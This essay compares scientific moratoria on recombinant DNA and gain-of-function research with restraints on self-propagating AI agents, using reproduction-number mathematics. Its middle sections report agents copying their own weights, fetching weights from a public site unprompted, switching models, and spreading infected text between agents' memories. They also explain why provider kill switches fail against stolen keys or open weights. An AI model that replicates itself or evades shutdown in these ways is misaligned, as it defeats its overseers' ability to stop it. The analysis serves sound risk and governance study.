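# Scientific moratoria on self-replicating synthetic life as a precedent for self-propagating AI agents

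## Why is something that copies itself harder to control?

A scientific moratorium is an agreed halt to a defined kind of work, usually until stated conditions are met. Biologists have used moratoria and similar restraints several times when their work might produce organisms that could multiply and never be recovered. In 1974 they paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism or virus a new or stronger property, because that research made pathogens more dangerous. Many biologists now ask that nobody ever make mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life.

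AI raises a similar problem. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works on a task by acting on a computer, for instance by running commands or browsing the web. A self-propagating agent can start more working copies of itself, or obtain the computing power to run them, without a person approving each copy. Researchers have produced such copying in tests. Whether the restraints used in biology would work on these agents depends first on what the two hazards have in common.

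A chemical spill usually does its damage nearby, because the chemical thins out and breaks down as it spreads. Spilling twice as much does roughly twice the harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes conventional weapons, whose effects stay local, from engineered pathogens, which can copy themselves and spread around the world. The amount of a pathogen released matters much less than whether it keeps copying itself.

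Australia's rabbits are a well-documented case. The Texas broadcaster KVIA reported that five rabbits came with the first British fleet in 1788 and that settlers made at least 90 more importations over the next 70 years. These had little effect. In 1859 a settler, Thomas Austin, received 24 rabbits from England, and nearly all of the country's 200 million wild rabbits descend from that shipment. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, by Joel Alves and others, established this descent from genetic evidence.

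### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies that each copy produces. If R is 2, one copy leads on average to 2, then 4, then 8. If R is 0.5, a hundred copies lead on average to 50, then 25, and soon none. Chance also matters, because a single copy may fail before making any others. *The Branching Process* (Xia, 2025) explains how to calculate the odds, using a method that began with Francis Galton's nineteenth-century question about how surnames disappear.

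Suppose that each copy makes a random number of further copies with mean R, and that these numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that counts show when there are many independent chances of success and each one is small. Let q be the chance that the whole lineage of one copy eventually dies out. If that copy makes three others, its lineage ends only if all three of theirs end, and the chance of that is q × q × q. Averaging over every possible number of copies, with the Poisson probabilities as weights, gives

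q = exp(R(q − 1)).

The value q = 1 always satisfies this equation, and the chance of extinction is the smallest non-negative solution. When R is 1 or less, no solution is smaller than 1, so every lineage dies out. When R is 1.5, q is about 0.42. Most of that risk comes early, with a 22% chance that the lineage ends within one generation, 31% within two and 36% within three. After that, the lineage has usually grown too large to die out by chance.

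With five independent releases, the probability that all five fail is 0.42^5, a little over 1%, so the chance that at least one takes hold is about 99%. The table gives Xia's values of q for three values of R above 1, along with the five-release results calculated from them.

| R | Chance that one release dies out | Chance that at least one of five takes hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 82% | 62% |
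| 1.5 | 42% | 99% |
| 2 | 20% | over 99.9% |

If each copy makes an average of 0.8 new copies (R = 0.8), the total number of copies is limited. One release leads on average to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 copies, counting the original. A thousand releases would lead to about 5,000 copies in total before the copying died out. So when R is below 1, harm is proportional to the amount released, as it is with a spill. When R is above 1, a larger release makes growth more likely to start, but once it starts, the amount released hardly matters.

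The rabbits seem to be a case of R rising above 1. If each of 90 importations had started one independent lineage with an R of only 1.1, the chance that all 90 failed would be about 3 in 100 million. This figure is rough, because rabbits breed in pairs and the importations were not alike. But it is much more likely that R was 1 or lower for the earlier animals, in the conditions in which people kept them, and well above 1 for Austin's.

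A species' R can vary widely from place to place. Xia gives the Asian hornet an average of 3.9 offspring in France, where it has one distantly related competitor, and 1.3 in South Korea, where it has seven close ones. The chance that a founding queen's line dies out is about 2% in France and 58% in South Korea. Defenders can change R too. *Early dynamics of transmission and control of COVID-19* (Kucharski, Russell et al., 2020) estimates that R in Wuhan fell from 2.35 one week before the travel restrictions of January 2020 to 1.05 one week after them, though with wide margins of error and some sign that the fall had begun earlier. Defenders can end an outbreak without finding every copy. If R is 1.5, preventing a little more than a third of new copies would push it below 1.

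### What the simple model leaves out

Real copying is usually more uneven than a Poisson distribution allows. Kucharski and colleagues calculated that one infected traveller would have only a 17% to 25% chance of starting a large outbreak if a few people caused most of the infections, as with SARS or MERS, compared with 80% under Poisson copying with an R of 2. With SARS-like spreading, the chance rose above 50% only with four or more introductions. AI agents have shown the same unevenness in experiments with malicious text that passes from one agent's memory to another's. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 53% of the 318 infected agents infected no others, while the most prolific 20% accounted for 69% of the transmissions. Many small escapes may therefore die out, and a run of them is weak evidence about whether the next will spread.

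The calculation also assumes that hosts are plentiful and that lineages do not affect one another, as *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control* spells out for epidemics. These assumptions can fail as an outbreak grows, so a value of R from its first weeks is a poor guide to its later course. In the agent experiments, R fell below 1 as fewer uninfected agents remained. Hosts and defenders also adapt. The myxoma virus, which Australian authorities introduced in 1950 to kill rabbits, cut rabbit numbers by more than 90%, but *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* reports that the rabbits were evolving resistance within two years.

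The assumption of independence matters more for AI, because agents can work together. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population whose members jointly try to obtain machines for new agents. The population grows when the chance of success, multiplied by the number of agents each member adds after a success, exceeds the fraction of agents lost in the meantime. If larger groups succeed more often, the population shrinks below a critical size and grows above it. Ecologists call this pattern in animals the strong Allee effect. In one example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need 20% to break even, so their number declines. A population of the same kind of agents would grow if it started with about 463.

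These figures are illustrative. The model assumes unlimited computing power, and Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any existing population is near such a threshold. But the model shows one way the amount released could matter after all, and why a safety test on a handful of agents might miss a danger that appears with hundreds.

### The parts of an agent and how it can spread

An AI agent needs weights, a harness and compute to run. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and whoever holds that file can run the model. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Compute is the processors and machine time the model runs on. In the experiments reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the largest model that copied itself took up about 119 gigabytes and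 ran on two specialised processors, which cloud companies rent out for $5 to $8 an hour. Smaller models ran on one processor, for $1 to $2 an hour.

Definitions of self-replication differ in how many of these parts the agent has to copy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires the agent to deploy all of them (its weights, its application code and the software environment that runs them) on other machines without human supervision. Grey and Segerie's "autonomous replication" also includes earning money and adapting to obstacles. A looser definition is more useful for the question of control, because an agent can also multiply by copying only some of its parts, and this changes who can stop it.

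When an AI agent copies its weights to new machines, each copy is complete and needs nothing from the machine it came from. The owner or operator of each machine can switch off the copy there, but nobody can switch off all of them. Air and colleagues write that there is "no single off switch". If the weights are open, so that anyone may download them, the website that offers them can withdraw the file, but existing copies keep running. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers has more control, because a model that customers reach only over the internet cannot send them its weights. The company loses that control if a thief, or the model itself, gets the file out.

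When an agent copies only its harness and instructions, the copy sends its requests to a model on a provider's servers, so the provider can cut it off by closing the account. *The rise of Moltbook* (Creative Collaboration, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as holding such a "kill switch" over OpenClaw, a popular harness that users mostly connect to those companies' models. The companies can see patterns of use and the instructions that agents receive, and could in principle spot accounts that behave like bots. This control is weaker if agents use stolen access keys, which look like those of ordinary customers, or if they can switch models. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reports that a testing laboratory saw agents switch models. The first provider cannot cut off an agent that has moved to a rival's model or to open weights on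 its own machine.

**Renting or taking more compute.** An agent usually combines this with one of the other routes, because new machines are useful only if something runs on them. If the agent rents machines, the cloud company has payment records and can close the account. If it breaks into machines, their owners have to notice before they can act. Crawley and Tanaka point to cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, as a precedent. Detection can be slow. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, while each copy in their experiments took less than about an hour to set up.

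Someone who knows how to stop a self-copying program, and wants to, may still be unable to do so. In 1988 the graduate student Robert Morris released a self-copying program that infected roughly a tenth of the computers on the early internet within 24 hours. *The rise of Moltbook* recounts that Morris tried to send instructions for removing it, but the program had clogged the network so badly that they did not get through.

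### Four kinds of restraint

Most measures that biologists and governments have used act before anything escapes. In a voluntary moratorium, researchers agree to stop, as they did in 1974. It can begin within weeks and needs no new law, but it binds only those who choose to comply. In a funding pause, a funder suspends money for a kind of work. This binds everyone who depends on that funder, but others can still legally do the work, so its effect depends on how much of the field the funder pays for. A legal prohibition applies no matter who pays for the work, and a state can punish those who break it, but only within its jurisdiction.

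The remaining arrangement is permission under containment, in which the work continues behind barriers and an authority decides whether anything may leave them. For example, according to *Domestic European Rabbits Oryctolagus cuniculus*, researchers who propose a new high-risk virus for pest control must assess it in laboratories of biosafety level 3 or 4, the two strictest of four tiers, before they ask for permission to release it. Such rules govern what happens in laboratories, but RHDV2, a rabbit virus that nobody had permission to release, reached Australia and New Zealand separately, perhaps on travellers' clothes or shoes.

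Suppose that a moratorium prevents four of five releases of something with an R of 1.5. By the extinction calculation, the chance that any release takes hold drops from 99% to 58%. For a chemical, the same moratorium would have prevented about four fifths of the harm. If R is above 1, either the restraint has to be nearly complete or someone has to be ready to bring R down after a release.

### Where software differs from organisms

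Software is easy to copy exactly. The myxoma virus produced numerous variants within two years of its release, most of them less virulent. A copied file of weights is identical to the original, so copying errors would not make a population of agents milder or more dangerous. Grey and Segerie expect copies that are better at evading detection to outlast the rest, but the differences between copies would have to come from changes that someone, or the agents themselves, made to the weights or the harness.

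Software still needs suitable hardware. In May 2026, Air and colleagues thought the main obstacle to spread outside the laboratory was probably finding servers that had the right processors and were easy to break into. That obstacle is shrinking. In October, Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported that a small model had run on eight of the nine types of hardware tried. Zhou and Freeman expect that small models may be months away from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. They expect the spread to be slow, with the number of copies taking days to double, but with no central point at which to shut them off.

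The most important difference between an agent and a virus, for restraint, is that an agent can have a target. A virus spreads to whatever susceptible hosts it meets, but a person can point an agent at chosen machines and launch it again after defenders remove it, so the number of releases depends on that person's persistence. An agent's own planning can also raise R, the average number of new copies each copy produces, by finding a way around whatever blocks the next copy. Air and colleagues saw a modest example of such planning in agents instructed to copy themselves. Most transferred the weights from the machine they had started on, but in some runs an agent worked out, without anyone suggesting it, that the same weights were available on Hugging Face, a public site for AI models, and downloaded them from there.

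## How did the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA work?

In 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history for a US bioethics commission, recounts that Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course in June 1971 and alarmed an instructor, Robert Pollack, who telephoned Berg to talk him out of it. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and never put the combined DNA into bacteria.

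Two years later such experiments became easy. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a simple method he had developed with Stanley Cohen for joining DNA from any two organisms. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a case study for a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, reports that the scientists discussed the hazards that evening. The next morning they voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine them. The academy put Berg in charge of a committee, which published its recommendations as a letter in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974.

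### What the letter asked scientists to defer

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to join them in deferring two types of experiment. Type 1 was making new plasmids, small pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria, if they might make a strain newly resistant to an antibiotic or newly able to produce a toxin. It also covered making plasmids that combined resistance to useful antibiotics in ways not already found in natural plasmids. Type 2 was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

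The committee asked only that scientists "carefully weigh" a further group of experiments, those joining other animal DNA to plasmids or to the DNA of bacterial viruses. It urged caution because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses. It did not ask for limits on any other work.

A researcher could usually tell from an experiment's ingredients, before starting, whether it was on the list. Nobody had to estimate how likely the product was to be dangerous, which would have been hard because the committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The list also took the decision away from the researchers planning the experiments, who were the least able to make it fairly. Grace reports that Berg and others noticed scientists judging their own experiments safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Besides considering danger,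 the committee kept the list short, partly so that more scientists would accept it.

The letter also called for the pause to last until someone had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the new molecules spreading. The committee asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a group to study the risks and write guidelines. It also called for an international meeting early in 1975, so anyone who put off an experiment knew roughly when scientists would reconsider it.

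### From a pause to graded rules

That meeting, at the Asilomar conference centre in California, ended on 27 February 1975, seven months after the letter appeared. The roughly 150 attendees agreed that most of the work should resume behind physical barriers, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They assigned experiments to four levels of containment and kept a fifth group on hold.

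| Level | Examples of experiments |
|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low risk | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily exchange genes |
| Moderate risk | Putting DNA from animal viruses, or unidentified DNA from mammals and birds, into weakened bacteria |
| Moderate or high risk | Making disease-causing bacteria resistant to more antibiotics |
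| Deferred | Using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens; using toxin genes; growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make harmful products |

Much of what the letter had asked scientists to defer, including the work with animal viruses, was now allowed under conditions, but toxin genes stayed off limits. The pause ended because scientists had a plan for preventing spread, using weakened bacteria and safer plasmids that they now expected to have soon. They had not yet measured the hazard, and the evidence had improved little in seven months. According to the statement, little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world.

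By January 1977, NIH had certified only two plasmids for work with mammalian DNA, so laboratories that wanted to use better ones had to keep waiting.

Grace writes that the organisers doubted the participants would reach a consensus and planned to issue the statement as their own. On the last evening, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained who might be liable if an experiment hurt someone, which frightened many of the scientists. The next day the participants insisted on a vote and overwhelmingly supported the recommendations. Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the letter, voted against them.

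NIH's new advisory committee met on the day the conference ended and adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. NIH issued the full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They specified the laboratory and the type of weakened organism for each class of experiment, and they barred researchers from using a plasmid before NIH had certified it. Every institution that received NIH funding had to name an investigator to supervise safety and report problems.

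*Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (Making Science Public, 2026) uses the philosophy of language to explain this step. The scientists at Asilomar had made a promise about their own conduct, and a body with authority could turn what they had promised into a rule for the whole field.

The statement had recommended starting with strict rules and revising them as knowledge grew. NIH did so, amending the guidelines nearly 30 times by 2010. Grace quotes Berg and Maxine Singer, another organiser, who wrote in 1995 that most recombinant DNA experiments were by then unregulated and that good high schools taught them.

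### Why scientists complied

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. Cook-Deegan also knows of no violation. But nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, so the evidence of compliance is largely what scientists said about themselves and one another.

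*A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025) notes that only a handful of laboratories in the world could do the work under debate. A breach would have been hard to hide from rivals once someone tried to publish the results. The number of capable laboratories would not have stayed small, because the new method used enzymes that anyone could buy.

The eleven signers who asked for restraint were also prominent in their field, and they were giving something up. They included Boyer and Cohen, who had invented the method and stood to gain most from using it first. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, wrote that the list "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology".

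NIH funded most American research in the field and made following its guidelines a condition of its grants. This explains much of the compliance with the guidelines but less of the compliance with the pause, which was not a condition of funding. Grace points out that compliance was just as complete when no funder enforced it. Fear of outside control may partly explain this, since many scientists expected the government to regulate them if they did not regulate themselves.

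The pause probably also worked because it was short. Researchers were racing to clone the first mammalian genes, which meant isolating the genes and having bacteria copy them. Because the halt applied to everyone, nobody lost their place in the race. Cook-Deegan compares the researchers to racing drivers who will "hold position for a few laps under the caution flag" but would object to a permanent limit on their engines.

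Even open sceptics complied. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who called the dangers imaginary, came under suspicion when an environmental group found that NIH had no safety agreement on file for his experiments. NIH held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months. Investigators then concluded that his laboratory had followed the guidelines throughout.

### Breaches, companies and a city council

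The best-known breach happened at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), early in 1977. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher, was competing with a group at Harvard and others to clone the rat insulin gene. In January, NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, but the NIH director still had to certify it before researchers could use it. Ullrich heard the news in two telephone calls and apparently did not know that approval and certification differed. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake with the growth hormone gene.

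By Cook-Deegan's account, Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid was uncertified. On 2 March he confirmed that he had the insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after the head of his laboratory had spoken to NIH's deputy director, and repeated the work with a plasmid that NIH certified in April. The laboratory's leaders announced the success in May without mentioning the first attempt. The breach became public on 30 September, when the reporter Nicholas Wade described it in *Science*.

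The experiment endangered nobody. Tests completed that May showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations, and that the certified plasmid Ullrich used instead was less safe. But neither the university nor NIH had told the public about the breach, and a patent case later revealed facts that their investigations had missed. If a breach of written rules at a leading laboratory could stay hidden for half a year, the lack of known breaches during the unwritten pause of 1974 is weaker evidence of compliance than it first appears.

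Donald Fredrickson, then NIH director, had to answer for the affair at a hostile Senate hearing in November 1977. In his diary, he admitted that the NIH office in charge had a staff of one and usually kept no records of telephone calls. He concluded, "It's vain to place all hope in the behavior of scientists" (Fredrickson, 1977, *Excerpt from Fredrickson's diary on a hearing with Adlai Stevenson III*).

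The only known deliberate violation came in 1980. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, while his university was still reviewing the plan. The rules still applied abroad because they covered any experiment with molecules made using federal money. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. The penalty was effective because he depended on NIH and on his reputation, but it came after the patients had received the DNA.

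NIH's guidelines did not bind privately funded work. Fredrickson's diary records that when Boyer's group at UCSF programmed bacteria to make the hormone somatostatin, nobody sent NIH the usual safety agreement, because the company Genentech had paid for the work. Even so, David Baltimore, one of the conference's organisers, told Grace that everyone in the industry obeyed every recommendation of NIH's committee. Grace attributes this to social pressure and strong incentives, and adds that companies had more money for safety than universities did. Baltimore was speaking from memory, but Cook-Deegan also found that privately funded researchers followed the rules voluntarily.

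**Local and national government.** The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, imposed its own moratorium on recombinant DNA research and lifted it early in 1977 after an angry debate. A review board made up mostly of non-scientists then oversaw experiments in the city. Several other local governments passed similar moratoria.

Washington also came under pressure. In November 1976 the Environmental Defense Fund (1976) and another environmental group petitioned the health secretary about regulating the research. By March 1977 Congress had two bills before it, and most observers expected some law to pass. Fourteen more bills followed over the next few years.

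None of the bills became law, and Cook-Deegan lists several reasons. Scientists increasingly agreed that accidents were unlikely to cause harm, and they lobbied hard against legislation. The cloning of the insulin gene drew attention to the benefits of the research. NIH had also added people from outside science to its advisory committee. Yet the insulin work had begun with the breach. Cook-Deegan thinks Congress might have passed a stricter law if news of the breach had come out in the spring of 1977, so the voluntary system may have survived partly because its main failure stayed hidden for six months.

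### The dispute over Asilomar

Admirers regard this process as a model of scientists governing themselves. Smyth and Pavlovich write in *Innovation and biotechnology* that the meeting produced guidelines based on the best science of the time because the scientists doing the experiments wrote them. Cook-Deegan calls the guidelines a "remarkable success" because they adapted to new knowledge and most scientists respected them.

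Critics think the scientists limited the agenda to keep control. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), wrote that Asilomar dealt with "the means, not the ends" of genetic engineering. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that this kind of self-regulation protects scientists' autonomy for a while but creates distrust in the long run.

The two sides agree on much of what happened. Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of genetically engineering people and of using the technique in weapons. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that the participants chose reform because they feared harsher rules from the federal government. He adds that most of them did not know that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme involving members of its friendly delegation, or that Stanford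 and UCSF had quietly sought a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Berg had learned of the patent application, to his horror, a few weeks before the meeting. Cobb thinks that if it had become known, the scientists' restraint would have looked like a way of getting rich.

Berg and Baltimore say the Asilomar meeting succeeded because they confined it to scientific questions. The dispute over research on human fetuses and embryos offers some support for this. Congress restricted federal funding for that research on moral grounds in 1974 and was still fighting over the restrictions in 1997, when Cook-Deegan was writing. No experiment could settle the dispute, and much of the work moved to private clinics. Scientists could test their fears about recombinant DNA, so they could agree on when to loosen the rules.

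The Asilomar participants had a stronger case for leaving out weapons than for leaving out the public. Berg said they had no control over germ warfare, and a resolution passed at Asilomar would probably not have stopped a secret Soviet programme. But giving the public a say was compatible with continued research. Cambridge let the research go ahead under the oversight of a board of mostly non-scientists, and the addition of outsiders to NIH's committee seems to have calmed the demand for legislation.

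Cohen and Boyer complained instead that the conference was bad for science. Boyer called it a nightmare, and Cohen said that people with contrary opinions were afraid to voice them. Grace reports that when a working group disagreed with the recommendations, the organisers refused to publish its views at length. Krimsky suspected the organisers feared that any sign of disunity would invite others to take control.

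In February 2025 about 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, in part to answer such criticisms. They included social scientists, artists and members of Indigenous groups, and discussed weapons, AI, mirror life and the release of engineered organisms. They produced 27 documents called "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only 10% of participants. Making Science Public observes that the entreaties ask other people to act and commit the signers to nothing, so a regulator has no promise to turn into a rule. Cobb is more forgiving, and says that the entreaties are beginnings, whereas the 1975 meeting had one limited aim that a vote could settle. The comparison suggests that a broader meeting has more difficulty agreeing on commitments. It does not show that the guest list was the cause, because the 2025 participants also had no existing pause to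 lift and no funder waiting for their answer.

### Why the feared hazards never appeared

No engineered bacterium caused the epidemics of cancer or untreatable infection that scientists had imagined. Either the precautions had worked or there had been little to guard against. The second explanation seems more likely, because NIH relaxed the rules step by step while researchers made enormous numbers of recombinant organisms, and Berg told Grace that nothing of serious consequence followed. Biologists also learned that bacteria pick up foreign DNA in nature all the time. The bacteriologist Bernard Davis had argued early on that engineered organisms would be at a disadvantage outside the laboratory. In effect, he expected their reproduction number (R) to be below 1, so that any escape would die out.

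The pause may still have been reasonable, because even a small chance of disaster can justify a seven-month delay. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better, and Grace found no strong evidence either way.

The episode never tested the precautions against a real hazard. The weakened *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than its designers had believed. In Grace's example of how much this might have mattered, an organism escapes about once a month and better laboratory practice halves the rate. If the organism causes brief stomach aches, the rules prevent half the harm, but if a single escape would devastate civilisation, they delay the disaster by about a month.

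It is also unknown whether the same scientists could have kept the work shut down for years. Their careers depended on the experiments, and a sizeable minority at Asilomar objected on principle to any constraint on science.

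## What did the pauses and bans on gain-of-function research achieve?

The biologists who paused their work in 1974 worried about organisms that might be dangerous. In the disputed gain-of-function experiments, scientists deliberately make a pathogen more dangerous, usually to learn which natural changes to watch for. Influenza researchers paused some of this work themselves in 2012. Since then the US government has restrained it mainly by deciding what to fund.

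| Restraint | In force | Work covered | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own pause | January 2012 to January 2013 | Making H5N1 influenza spread more easily between mammals | No count; 39 scientists signed |
| US funding pause | October 2014 to December 2017 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or harmful | About 20, of which about half later won exemptions |
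| US case-by-case review | From December 2017 | Enhancing pathogens able to cause a pandemic | 4 reviewed |
| US funding suspension | Since mid-2025 | Making any pathogen more dangerous | 40 |
| US funding ban | Dated July 2026 | Seven kinds of outcome, for any pathogen | None reviewed by early December 2026 |

### The ferret experiments and the pause of 2012

H5N1 is a bird influenza virus that sometimes infects people but rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists often use ferrets to study human respiratory disease because the two species have similar respiratory systems, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam introduced a few mutations and then passed the virus from ferret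 to ferret until it spread without help. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin put a mutated H5N1 gene into the human influenza virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic.

The teams had found mutations that might allow H5N1 to start a human pandemic. Anyone who read their methods could try to make the same viruses. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Opponents replied that health officials needed the list of mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in poultry. They also pointed out that nobody had a workable system for giving the details only to those officials.

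The board changed its mind in March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause. They agreed not to make H5N1 viruses that spread more easily between mammals, and not to experiment with the ones they had already made. They wanted time to explain the work to the public and to let governments decide on safeguards. Sixty days proved too short, so they extended the pause to about a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the researchers resumed in January 2013 and that the US government released new rules for H5N1 and other pathogens the next month. Researchers who depended on US funding had to wait for those rules before resuming.

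The pause gave governments time to write rules, but unlike the 1974 pause, it came too late to affect the experiments that had caused the alarm. By January 2012, the ferret viruses were in freezers in two countries, and the journals had the papers. The attempt to contain the knowledge by restricting publication failed within six months.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

Three lapses at US government laboratories in 2014, involving anthrax, H5N1 and forgotten vials of smallpox, revived the argument over gain-of-function research. On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments that scientists could expect to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the severe respiratory diseases SARS and MERS, more transmissible or more harmful. It also asked scientists already doing such work, with public or private money, to stop voluntarily.

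NIH at first applied the pause to about 20 projects and later exempted about half of them. Some of the exempted researchers were adapting the MERS virus to mice so that they could test drugs and vaccines in an animal that would fall ill. A virus adapted to mice has gained a function, but few people saw it as a likely cause of a human pandemic.

The pause lasted a little over three years, while the NSABB and outside consultants studied the risks and benefits. In 2016 the board proposed singling out the small group of experiments that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. Its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), then began to review the riskiest proposals individually before NIH could fund them.

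ASPR's *Research Reviews*, the department's public record, lists all four projects that went through this process. Two had passed NIH's scientific review in 2013 but lost funding for their risky experiments because of the pause. One concerned how H7N9, another bird influenza virus, might become able to spread through the air, and the other concerned how bird influenza viruses pass between mammals. NIH referred both for review in 2018. The reviewers asked for changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits, and found that no safer method would answer the same questions equally well. NIH released the money for the modified experiments in 2019, so the pause had delayed them by more than four years.

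NIH referred the other two projects in 2019 and 2024, and both times the reviewers rejected the part that would have enhanced a pathogen. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project and none of the 2024 one. So the review could stop an experiment that scientific reviewers had already approved, which the 2012 pause had not done.

Four projects in about seven years is still very few. Perhaps few scientists wanted to do such work, or the prospect of review put them off. NIH may also have failed to refer projects that deserved a closer look. *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against this research, reports that the government's own advisers, the NSABB, called for broader rules after finding that NIH sent few projects for scrutiny. The reviewers also met in secret, and only the board and a few members of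 Congress knew who they were.

The definition may explain part of the shortfall. As GAO describes it, the review covered proposals to enhance pathogens that were already likely to be capable of causing wide and uncontrollable disease. A virus that nobody expected to spread among people could fall outside the review, even if the planned experiment might enable it to spread. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS adopt standard terms for identifying these proposals and tell the public more about how it judged them. HHS had done neither by December 2025.

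Carrie Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, defended the American rules before a Senate committee, calling them imperfect but arguably the most rigorous oversight of pathogen research in the world. She may well be right, since many countries had no such review, but her comparison does not address the complaint that NIH rarely used the review.

### The 2024 policy and Executive Order 14292

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that would have merged the rules for research that could create or use enhanced pandemic pathogens with the rules for "dual use" research. Dual use research has results that someone could use to cause harm, for instance by making a weapon. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that more studies would have needed special review, though fewer than under a proposal from the previous year.

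Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had long argued for tighter control, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but he regretted how little the government would tell the public about the risky projects.

Universities were preparing to apply the policy from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order also required the government to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend funding for such research in the United States at least until the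 new policy was ready. The science office also had to develop a strategy for research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

On 7 May, NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and withdrew its instructions for applying the 2024 policy. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, dealt with projects already under way. According to the University of Maine, NIH would end support for the foreign projects covered by the order and suspend it for all the others. NIH also told the scientists it funded to check their own work for anything that met the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

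The suspension affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics found this odd, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. NIH also stopped some antibody research that wasn't directly connected to a pathogen.

Yet opponents of gain-of-function research were unhappy too. The 120 days ran out in early September 2025 without a new policy. Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. It quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the new rules, calling the delay "very disappointing".

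The policy was dated 20 July 2026 and released on 28 July, more than ten months late. Unlike the 1974 pause, which had a set meeting date, the 2025 suspension was to last until the government had written its own rules, and the scientists whose work had stopped could not speed that up.

### What the July 2026 policy forbids

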